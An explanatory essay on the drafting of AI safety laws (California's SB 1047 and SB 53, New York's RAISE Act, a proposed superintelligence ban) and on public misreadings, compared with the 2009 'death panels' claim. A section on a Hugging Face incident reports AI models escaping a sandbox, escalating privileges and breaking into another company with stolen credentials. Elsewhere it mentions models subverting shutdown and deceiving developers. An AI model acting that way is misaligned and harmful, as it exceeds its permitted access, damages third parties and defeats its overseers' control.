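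## How did later AI bills word the same duties, and did the disputes change?

Scott Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Between the veto and the signing, he asked a working group for advice on regulating the largest models. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047.

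New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul disliked the wording, and Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that she proposed replacing the whole text with California's. She signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The result, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's definitions word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

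### From reasonable care to a published promise

Under SB 1047's final text, a court could have found a developer careless even if the developer had fully followed its own safety protocol. SB 53 has no such outside standard of care. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the enacted law, sets out the main duty. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

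The legislature did not specify how safe a model has to be. It wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings impose no duty. The law does not ban releasing a dangerous model, and it has no shutdown requirement.

Suppose one company promises in its framework never to release a model that passes a certain hacking test, and another promises only to review such models case by case. Both then release models that pass the test. The first company has broken the law, while the second has complied if it held its review. Developers therefore have a legal reason to promise less or to promise vaguely, although customers and the press may push for stronger, clearer promises.

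| | SB 1047 (enrolled) | SB 53 | RAISE (amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spend over $100 million training a model above 10^26 FLOPs, or enough on fine-tuning one | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| Which harms count | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harms | Over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | The same |
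| Level of safety | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's framework promises | The same |
| Models changed by others | Original developer must take care over derivatives | No separate rule | No separate rule, but the developer may blame others for harm |
| False statements | Existing law on documents given to public agencies | Civil penalty, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same |
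| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two state laws differ slightly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, reports that they require identical frameworks, but New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it. New York also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

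### The $500 million line

SB 1047 classified models by training cost, so developers had to estimate cloud prices. SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties, such as publishing the model's intended uses and reporting serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must have a framework.

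Revenue is easier to establish than the market price of computing power, but it is a weak measure of danger. A laboratory that earned $400 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not need a framework until 2027, whatever models it released before then. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

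CalChamber and two technology trade associations objected to SB 53's revenue threshold in a joint letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, quotes the letter at length. The groups argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a powerful model with a small team, and that the governor's working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. This was a fair policy argument, but they misdescribed the bill. They wrote that it focused on models above 10^26 operations "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, although it also placed the lighter duties on smaller frontier developers.

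In 2024, Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz argued over whether SB 1047 would apply to companies outside California. New York's drafters also settled that question for their own bill by limiting RAISE to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". SB 53, like SB 1047, doesn't specify a connection with California, and Morrison Foerster concluded that it may apply to companies elsewhere.

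### How "dangerous capabilities" became part of "catastrophic risk"

In the July 2025 version of SB 53, a catastrophic risk had to involve a "dangerous capability", and a separate definition listed four of these, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that month, *SB 53* (2025). In September the legislature moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, so readers no longer had to combine two definitions.

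The enacted law covers models that give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, models that evade their developer's or user's control, and models that commit a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It drops SB 1047's catch-all for comparable harms and replaces the undefined "mass casualties" with "more than 50 people".

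The move also changed what the definition covers. The July list included a capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted text covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful supervision. In the earlier example, a skilled team uses a model to save four weeks on an attack against a power grid. If the damage were $2 billion instead of $600 million, the July text would have covered the attack, but the enacted text probably would not, because people were directing it.

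The legislature also shortened "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "single incident". If an unsupervised model stole $10,000 from each of 150,000 people, the loss would be $1.5 billion. The July wording plainly covered this as a scheme. Under the enacted wording, competent readers could disagree about whether it was one incident or 150,000. The definition became wider in one respect, since the July version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

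SB 53 improved the exclusion for public information. SB 1047 had left it unclear whether a model that explained a difficult textbook was repeating accessible information. SB 53 excludes information only if it is public "in a substantially similar form" and from a source other than a foundation model. An explanation that a novice can follow is usually not similar in form to the textbook, so the exclusion would apply only if someone had published a comparable explanation.

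### Models that someone else has changed

SB 53 dropped the concept of a derivative, along with the drafting error in its definition. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. The two firms in the earlier example, which fine-tuned another company's model with 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, would have no duties. A developer's own training runs are added together, so a company that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs and later added 5 × 10^25 would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

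SB 53 is less clear about the original developer's duties. The developer must publish a framework covering "its" frontier models and report incidents "pertaining to" them. Neither phrase makes clear whether those models include a copy of its published weights that an outsider has altered. The trade associations asked the legislature to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such exclusion. Their complaint was reasonable, though a developer that misread the law risked much less than it would have under the 2024 bill. It might owe a penalty for a missing report, but SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General sue for the harm itself.

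New York went slightly further, preserving a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's approval memorandum, which shows that she also wanted to let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting incidents with models modified by unaffiliated parties. The reporting section of the final act doesn't include this provision. A developer could presumably do this anyway, because the act asks for only a "short and plain statement" and allows amended reports.

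### Honest mistakes and false statements

SB 53 forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The July version had no exception for honest mistakes. In September the legislature exempted any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

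A developer must meet both conditions to qualify for that exception. Suppose an executive sincerely announces that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, without reading her team's test results, which show that it can. She would not have committed perjury under the 2024 text, because she believed what she said, but her company could be fined under SB 53, because her belief was unreasonable. The new rule covers carelessness that the perjury clause did not, but nobody can go to prison for breaking it.

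The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. New York copied this arrangement. A smaller frontier developer that lied about this risk would break the law without owing a penalty under it, although other laws against deception might apply.

### What opponents said about SB 53 and RAISE

In their September letter, the trade associations wrote that SB 53 imposed "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". The law does penalise a failure to publish a compliant document and does not limit this to serious failures, so the fear had a basis in the text. But $1 million was the maximum, and the fine had to depend on the severity of the violation. The associations also called the 15-day deadline for incident reports inflexible, since a developer might not know all the facts by then. The version of the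 bill they were discussing already let developers file a short report and amend it later.

Their complaint about vague language concerned the whistleblower protection, which depends on a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. They called these terms inherently subjective. Reasonable people could disagree about what is substantial, but an employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that such a danger exists.

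In June 2025, the technology trade group NetChoice made a broader charge against RAISE, calling it "exacting, yet vague" in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025). The bill then still prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much like the one in SB 1047. Hochul partly agreed. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). After she announced the agreement to follow California, the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed "clearer expectations" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

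None of these opponents claimed that developers would go to jail for failing to foresee misuse or would have to prove their models safe. They wrote more about cost, coverage and conflicting state rules. The sample is small, however, and lobbyists writing to a committee or a governor may be more careful than campaigners addressing the public. The letters are evidence that arguments about what the bills required became less heated, but not that misstatements disappeared.

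### Better wording, or weaker duties?

Clearer drafting is only one possible reason. A company has less cause to dispute the meaning of a duty it can largely write for itself, and the penalties were also far smaller. For the $150 million model in the earlier example, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have fallen from $15 million to $1 million. New York made a similar cut, from $10 million to $1 million. In September 2025, the committee's staff listed more than a dozen ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, including removing independent audits.

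AI companies' positions changed as well. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, fully backed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and in an August letter to Newsom it compared state AI rules to the California environmental law that had made housing harder to build. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that a year later OpenAI asked the state to make SB 53 stricter. OpenAI also announced support for four other California bills and for mandatory national safety rules.

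Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules might protect established firms from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who noted that some companies now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

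Comparing New York's original RAISE bill with SB 53 partly separates these causes. Both were before their legislatures in the same year, so national politics was much the same for both. RAISE had the heavier duties, and critics called it vague, but they did so less often after legislators rewrote it. Politics alone therefore does not explain the difference. But the rewrite made the act both clearer and weaker, and there is no way to tell which change satisfied the critics.

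### OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework

A dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under OpenAI's framework this rating triggered special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

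OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies.

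Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's amendments for one of its sponsors and was now general counsel of Encode, rejected the defence, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI could have done so under the law, which allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

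The argument had the same form as those of 2024, but now OpenAI was explaining what it had meant by its own words, as Wiener had done with "a covered model". The objection to relying on an author's intention applies to OpenAI too, because the public and the Attorney General can hold a company only to what it published.

Few settled rules govern how to read a company's framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they also hesitate to impose penalties based on unclear language, and that would favour OpenAI. SB 53 contains the same instruction as SB 1047 to construe the act liberally, but the instruction doesn't extend to a company's framework.

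Ambiguity might also help OpenAI defend its statement that it was "confident in our compliance", which the rule on false statements covers. If the framework has two reasonable readings, the company could more easily show that its statement was reasonable, even if a court later chose the other reading.

The allegation remains unproven, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. But the dispute shows that ambiguity can shift from the statute to company documents. SB 53 plainly requires a company to comply with its framework, and the disagreement was over what the framework required. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law let the company choose its own plan.

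### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Some disputes still concerned the statute. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had switched off their safety filters. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covered only incidents that killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and it expressly excluded this kind of safety evaluation.

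KQED's conclusion is defensible, but neither reason given for it is quite right. The definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts, and the last requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to those "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception of its own staff.

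Whether OpenAI had to report the incident therefore depends mainly on the word "deceptive". The models exploited an unknown software flaw, gave themselves greater privileges and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached the internet. In ordinary English, this is better described as breaking in than as deceiving anyone, though a reader might argue that attackers who take privileges they were never given deceive the systems that check for them. The models also used stolen credentials, which is closer to deception, but they used them against Hugging Face, not their developer.

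The case would have been easier under the July 2025 text, which counted any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Hugging Face presumably had to pay for its response to the break-in. The legislature removed those words in September. New York then copied California's narrower definition, including the word "deceptive", so the same question could arise there from 2027.

### Would the superintelligence ban cover today's models?

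The public argument over the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act began before there was a text to check. On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced "forthcoming legislation" from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Marcus (2026) opposed it the same day in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He had defended SB 1047 two years earlier and still wanted a federal AI agency, but he thought the proposal went too far and that Sanders's own post about it described only "a defensible subset". The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

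The sponsors describe superintelligence in different ways. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders defining it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president suggested that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Such a model might meet the summary's definition without being smarter than every human.

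The bill also targets systems with dangerous abilities that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The factual part of this claim is well supported. The sponsors' examples of dangerous abilities are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and OpenAI's models had carried out one such attack in July.

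It is less clear from the sponsors' statements whether the bill would "criminalize" those models. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying the act would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". According to the summary, however, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, and only superintelligence itself would be destroyed. A company offering such a model would be breaking the law on the first account, but on the second it might be able to repair the model and keep it. Reason's reading was defensible because it followed the first account, which came from the sponsors.

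Sanders and Casar could also accept that existing systems have these traits and reply that this is why they want a ban. The disagreement would then be about policy rather than the text. The summary provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years, so critics who in 2026 warned of jail were describing the proposal correctly.

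## Which drafting choices survive public argument?

Lawyers divide legal commands into rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive no faster than is reasonable is a standard, and California's Vehicle Code contains both. SB 1047 also used rules, such as a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs and a 72-hour deadline, to settle which models it covered and when developers had to report incidents, but it used a standard, reasonable care, for the level of safety.

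Simple rules are easy to quote accurately, but they go out of date and companies can plan around them. Drafters can instead use standards, which adapt to new circumstances but leave room for alarming predictions. They can reduce both problems if they accept some drawbacks, but no wording can protect a bill from claims that have no basis in its text.

### The economics of rules and standards

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a judge does it for a standard afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, because each person has to predict what a judge will decide and the judge then has to decide it. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to behave as the law intends if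 they can easily find out what it requires.

Rules are worth the extra drafting cost when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a precise testing rule for AI models would cost the state $9 million more to write than a standard, but would save developers $900,000 in legal advice on each model. The rule becomes cheaper overall after ten models. If testing methods change so fast that the legislature has to rewrite the rule after every five models, the standard is cheaper. In 2024 only a handful of companies were close to training a covered model and the science was changing quickly, so this reasoning favoured a standard for the safety duty.

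Public argument over a bill is a reason to prefer rules to standards, even when the law would bind very few companies. Thousands of founders, researchers and journalists had to interpret SB 1047 just to argue about it, and few of them paid for legal advice. They could check a rule like the "$100 million" threshold in seconds, but not a standard like "reasonable assurance".

Only simple rules have this advantage. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguished how finely a law divides kinds of behaviour from when it makes those divisions. The June exception to the shutdown duty, which depended on how a licence had been granted and negotiated, was a rule because the drafters settled its content in advance, but few people could have repeated it correctly.

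Later economists questioned some of the assumptions behind this kind of analysis. A precise rule guides companies no better than a vague standard if they never read the law, and companies that do read it may not weigh costs and benefits rationally. A standard can also encourage strategic behaviour when only the company knows what a precaution costs. Under SB 1047's final text, courts were to compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors, which might have given the leading developers a shared interest in keeping their protocols modest.

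Rules have loopholes. A company could have trained a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOPs and had no obligations under SB 1047, although the model would have been about as capable as one just above the threshold. A reasonable care standard has no such cutoff, but it is so open-ended that nobody could refute a critic who predicted that juries would find every developer careless.

### Drafting techniques and their costs

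In August 2024, the legislature adopted "reasonable care", a legal term with a settled meaning. Lawyers can look up such a term, but it may mean little to anyone else. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* called "unreasonable risk" an extremely common legal standard and defined it as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". An engineer deciding whether to release a model would learn nothing from that definition. Borrowing a legal term also brings in court decisions about cars and tugboats, which may not suit AI.

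Drafters can also define a standard by both what it requires and what it does not, which gives readers a definition to quote instead of the reading they most fear. But that precision can make a bill harder to pass, because legislators who disagree about how strict a duty should be can all vote for a vague phrase. In interviews for Victoria Nourse and Jane Schacter's *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (2002), staff of the US Senate Judiciary Committee said they valued clear text but sometimes left a point vague on purpose to get an agreement.

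Naming the person bound in every clause would have helped answer Andreessen Horowitz's claim that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The sponsors answered it in their summary, which said that only developers and operators of computing clusters had obligations, apart from a whistleblower rule for contractors. The bill itself had no such sentence. Such a list has to be complete, though, and this one left out auditors. The California Legislature's enrolled text forbade auditors to knowingly misrepresent anything material in their reports, and allowed fines if they did. If the bill had included the summary's sentence, an auditor might have been able to argue that it was exempt.

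Another technique is to state exclusions beside the duty, as the enrolled bill did in its definition of critical harm. It put three exclusions straight after the list of harms, where anyone who looked up the list would see them. Dean Ball still left one out when he criticised the cyberattack clause, but his readers could easily find it in the bill.

Exclusions can also change the meaning of the words around them. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff for *Statutory Interpretation From the Inside* (2013), and many said they deliberately added redundant words to bills, for instance to reassure an interest group. Courts, however, avoid treating words as redundant. If a bill excludes one harmless activity only to reassure its supporters, a court may infer that similar activities are covered.

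Protection for good-faith errors could have answered the claim that developers would go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The drafters included the word "knowingly" in the clause on auditors and could have added it to the clause on the officer's certificate, though perjury law already required knowledge. A broader protection that also covered civil penalties could reward executives for not reading their own test results. SB 53 avoids that by also requiring the mistake to be reasonable, but this means nobody can promise founders that an honest mistake is always safe.

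Examples can clarify an ambiguous word faster than a definition. India's Penal Code of 1860 includes short illustrations after many of its offences. Calvin's virology example would have helped clarify "accessible" if it had been in the bill, but it was in a sponsor's overview and had no legal force. Lawmakers have to agree on every example, though, and examples become outdated quickly in a field like AI. Readers may also assume that the law covers only the examples, and opponents will quote the most frightening one.

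The last technique is to publish a dated comparison with each amendment. Calvin's overview came close, but it was dated 15 August, and he wrote in it that the bill's text would be updated "in the coming days". The text appeared on 19 August, so for four days readers could not check an advocate's account of the amendments against it. The sponsors' summary had no date or version. It listed the fine for cluster operators as $50,000 per violation, while the enrolled bill allowed $100,000 for violations after the first. The summary may have been wrong, or it may have described slightly earlier wording, and readers cannot tell which without a date.

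California already prints amended bills with deleted words struck through and new words in italics, but copies can lose the formatting, so that the deleted and new words run together. In one bill-tracking site's copy of the 5 June text, the test seems to be whether a developer "can reasonably exclude the possibility provide reasonable assurance". Someone who read that copy could honestly have believed that both standards applied. A neutral office could write a plain comparison of the old and new wording, but in August 2024 it would have had to produce two in four days, and people could have misquoted those too.

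### Redrafting three phrases from SB 1047

The three redrafts below are illustrations, written to test the techniques. The first replaces the one-sentence definition of reasonable assurance, which ruled out certainty and set no minimum:

> "Reasonable assurance" means the degree of confidence that a careful developer of a similarly powerful model would require before releasing it, given the severity of the possible harm and the tests available. It does not mean certainty. A harm does not by itself show that the developer lacked reasonable assurance.

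The second replaces the shutdown list of 20 June, which limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on covered models:

> "Full shutdown" means that the developer stops the training and operation of its covered model, and of every modified or unmodified copy, on all computers that the developer controls. A developer controls a computer if the developer has both the technical means and the legal right to stop the model there. This chapter does not require a developer to be able to stop a model on any other computer.

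The third replaces the enrolled definition of a fine-tuned derivative, which by mistake required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million:

> "Covered model derivative" includes a copy of a covered model that anyone has fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning created a new covered model under subdivision (e).

| Phrase | Most hostile plausible reading before | Most hostile plausible reading after |
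|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | A court could demand anything short of near-certainty, so a developer that was 95 percent sure might still break the law | After a disaster, jurors could decide that no careful developer would have released the model |
| Full shutdown | A developer must be able to switch off every copy that strangers have downloaded | A developer must be able to switch off a customer's copy if their contract allows it, so developers will give up that right |
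| Fine-tuned derivative | A copy whose safeguards someone removed for a few dollars is not a derivative, so the original developer can ignore it | The original developer must plan for changes on which strangers might spend $22 million |

The first redraft helps least. It is more than five times as long as the original sentence and gives developers a comparison, but the standard still depends on what a jury thinks a careful developer would do. Jurors may judge by the outcome alone, even though the redraft's last sentence prohibits this. Companies could also argue that nobody in the industry was more careful than they were.

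The shutdown redraft removes the reading that alarmed open-weight developers, but it creates an incentive for companies to give up their legal right to recall a model, because doing so could free them from part of the duty. Giving up that right would make everyone less safe. The drafters could have dropped the words "and the legal right", but then a company technically able to break into its customers' machines might count as controlling those machines.

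The third redraft is shorter than the original and repeats no numbers, so the drafters could not have miscopied a condition. It also classifies the awkward cases correctly. Fine-tuning with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs for $9 million meets the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so the result stays a derivative, whereas under the enrolled text it was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Readers do have to turn to another subdivision to find the thresholds. The remaining hostile reading is an unflattering description of the policy, and its $22 million figure is accurate at the compute price in the earlier example. Opponents could still object to the policy, but supporters could not accuse them of misreading the bill.

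### The "death panels" claim

In July 2009 Democrats in the US House of Representatives proposed that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pay doctors to discuss end-of-life care with their patients. KFF Health News' *What The House Health Bill Says About End-Of-Life Care* reproduces the wording. Section 1233 defined an "advance care planning consultation" as a consultation between a patient and a practitioner, if the patient had not had one in the previous five years. It then listed what "such consultation shall include", such as explanations of living wills and hospice care.

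*Why the “Death Panel” Myth Wouldn’t Die* (Nyhan, 2010) traces what happened next. On 16 July, Betsy McCaughey, a former lieutenant governor of New York, said on the radio that Congress would "make it mandatory" for people on Medicare to have a session every five years on how to end their lives sooner. On 7 August, Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008, wrote that her parents and her baby, who had Down syndrome, would have to stand before Obama's "death panel" so that bureaucrats could decide whether they were worthy of health care.

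These were different kinds of error. McCaughey's claim was unsupported, because "shall" governed what the consultation had to cover, not whether a patient had to have one. But a hurried reader could have misread the word. The British government's drafting office discourages its lawyers from using "shall", though "must include" would have been just as easy to misread here. The provision would have been clearer if it had named the person bound, as in "the practitioner must explain", and said that patients could refuse.

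Some critics asked for roughly that. First Things' *Obamacare Confusion* proposed stating that patients would not lose benefits if they refused counselling, and complained that the House committees had barely changed the language. First Things' *End of Life Counseling in the Health Care System Transformation Bill* quotes a more moderate objection from the journalist Charles Lane, who wrote that the consultations were not mandatory but "aren't quite 'purely voluntary'" either. The magazine pointed to doctors' financial incentives, which were a defensible basis for predicting how doctors would behave.

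The House later added the word "Voluntary" to the section's heading. It passed the bill 220 to 215 on 7 November, according to Compassion & Choices' *House Passes Bill With Advance Care Planning Provision* (2009). Roll Call's *Resuscitate End-of-Life Counseling* (2009) reports that the Senate Finance Committee had already left such consultations out of its version because of the controversy. The final law did not include the payment clause.

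No redraft could have answered Palin's claim, because no clause in any version created a panel to judge individual patients. Nyhan called such claims especially insidious because they "cannot be addressed in the bill itself". He also found that an explicit disclaimer may not help. President Clinton's 1993 health bill stated that nothing in it prohibited "an individual from purchasing any health care services". McCaughey still wrote in *The New Republic* that the law would prevent people from buying basic coverage outside the system, and her article, which cited page numbers from the bill, won a National Magazine Award.

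### How long did the claim last, and did corrections work?

By mid-August 2009, within about a week of Palin's post, 86 percent of Americans had heard the claim. Of those, 30 percent believed it and 20 percent did not know whether it was true. People who thought they understood the plan were not always better informed. In Nyhan's statistical model of a September 2009 poll, a typical Republican who felt well informed about the plan had an 84 percent chance of believing the claim, compared with 73 percent for one who did not. A typical Democrat had a 15 percent chance if they felt well informed and a 36 percent chance if they did not.

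Many people still believed in death panels after the clause was removed. KFF's *What “Death Panels” Can Teach Us About Health Misinformation* reports that in 2010, 41 percent of the public thought the Affordable Care Act contained them. In early 2012, 36 percent said so in response to a similar question.

Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested ways of correcting the rumour that the US health care law required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss options including euthanasia. In May 2010 he gave nearly 1,600 people different news stories about the law, or no story, and asked whether the law required such meetings. Among those who read no story, 50 percent rejected the rumour. Reading the rumour without a correction lowered that figure by 5 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Adding a correction raised it by about 10 points compared with the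 rumour alone. The highest figure was 58 percent, for a story that ended with a Republican senator rejecting the rumour. Among people who passed a test of attention, his statement did better than a Democrat's, though that gap was not statistically significant.

A week later Berinsky questioned about 700 of the attentive participants again. Among those who had read the Republican correction, the share rejecting the rumour had fallen by about 10 points, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. He also found evidence that repeating a rumour strengthens it, even when a correction follows. If so, a sponsor's list of "myths and facts" about a bill may help spread the myths.

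In March 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel showed 948 people a mock article about Palin's claim (*The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, 2013). For half of them, the article ended by explaining why experts thought she was wrong. The correction reduced belief among people who knew little about politics and felt neutral or warm towards Palin, and among knowledgeable people who disliked her. It increased belief among knowledgeable people who liked her very much. That last result is based on few people, because only 19 percent of the sample answered at least four of the five knowledge questions correctly, and most of them were not admirers of Palin. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable sign of such a backfire, and it is probably a smaller problem than the fading of a correction's effect over time.

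The closest equivalent in 2024 to the Republican senator was Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, who conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury. Supporters might have persuaded more people by quoting him than by quoting Wiener. Nyhan preferred to deter false claims by publicly naming the people responsible and pressing the media to stop giving them airtime. He pointed out that journalists challenged McCaughey far more in 2009 than in 1994, but the death-panel claim still spread widely.

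### Do rough early drafts help or hurt?

SB 1047's history gives some support to publishing early, so that outsiders have time to find the mistakes that even careful drafters make. Critics and committee staff found problems that the drafters had missed, including the unlimited definition of a derivative and the shutdown duty that extended to devices held by "a person", and the legislature fixed both. But the faulty definition of a fine-tuned derivative had been in print for at most nine days when the Assembly voted, and nobody corrected it.

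The argument against this is that many people read a bill, or read about it, only once. CalChamber was still describing the spring version of SB 1047 in August. In a July 2010 poll cited by Berinsky, 26 percent of Americans thought the health law required elderly patients to discuss end-of-life options with officials, and another 28 percent were unsure. Congress had passed the law months earlier without the payment clause. The poll does not prove that the first wording caused the belief, because politicians and broadcasters had kept repeating the claim, and there is no way to test whether including the word "voluntary" from the start would have made a difference.

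The polls also measured the views of the general public rather than those of the people who decide whether a bill passes. Nyhan found that support for Obama's plan did not appear to change while the death-panel claim was at its height, and the law passed. The audience for SB 1047 was smaller and more specialised, and legislators had staff to read each amendment. Outdated impressions probably influenced public opinion and open letters more than they influenced votes.

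Early publication seems worth the risk for technical definitions, because engineers outside the legislature often know more about them than the drafters. It is less useful for penalties and for deciding who is bound, because outside expertise adds little there and campaigners take their slogans from those clauses. One compromise is to publish a consultation draft, as the British government does with some bills so that a parliamentary committee can take evidence before the formal process begins. This gives opponents more time to campaign, and a Californian sponsor would have to start well before the February deadline for introducing bills. Wiener could have left SB 1047's perjury penalty out from the start, without waiting for critics, since the legislature removed it in August without changing what developers had to do to make their models safe.
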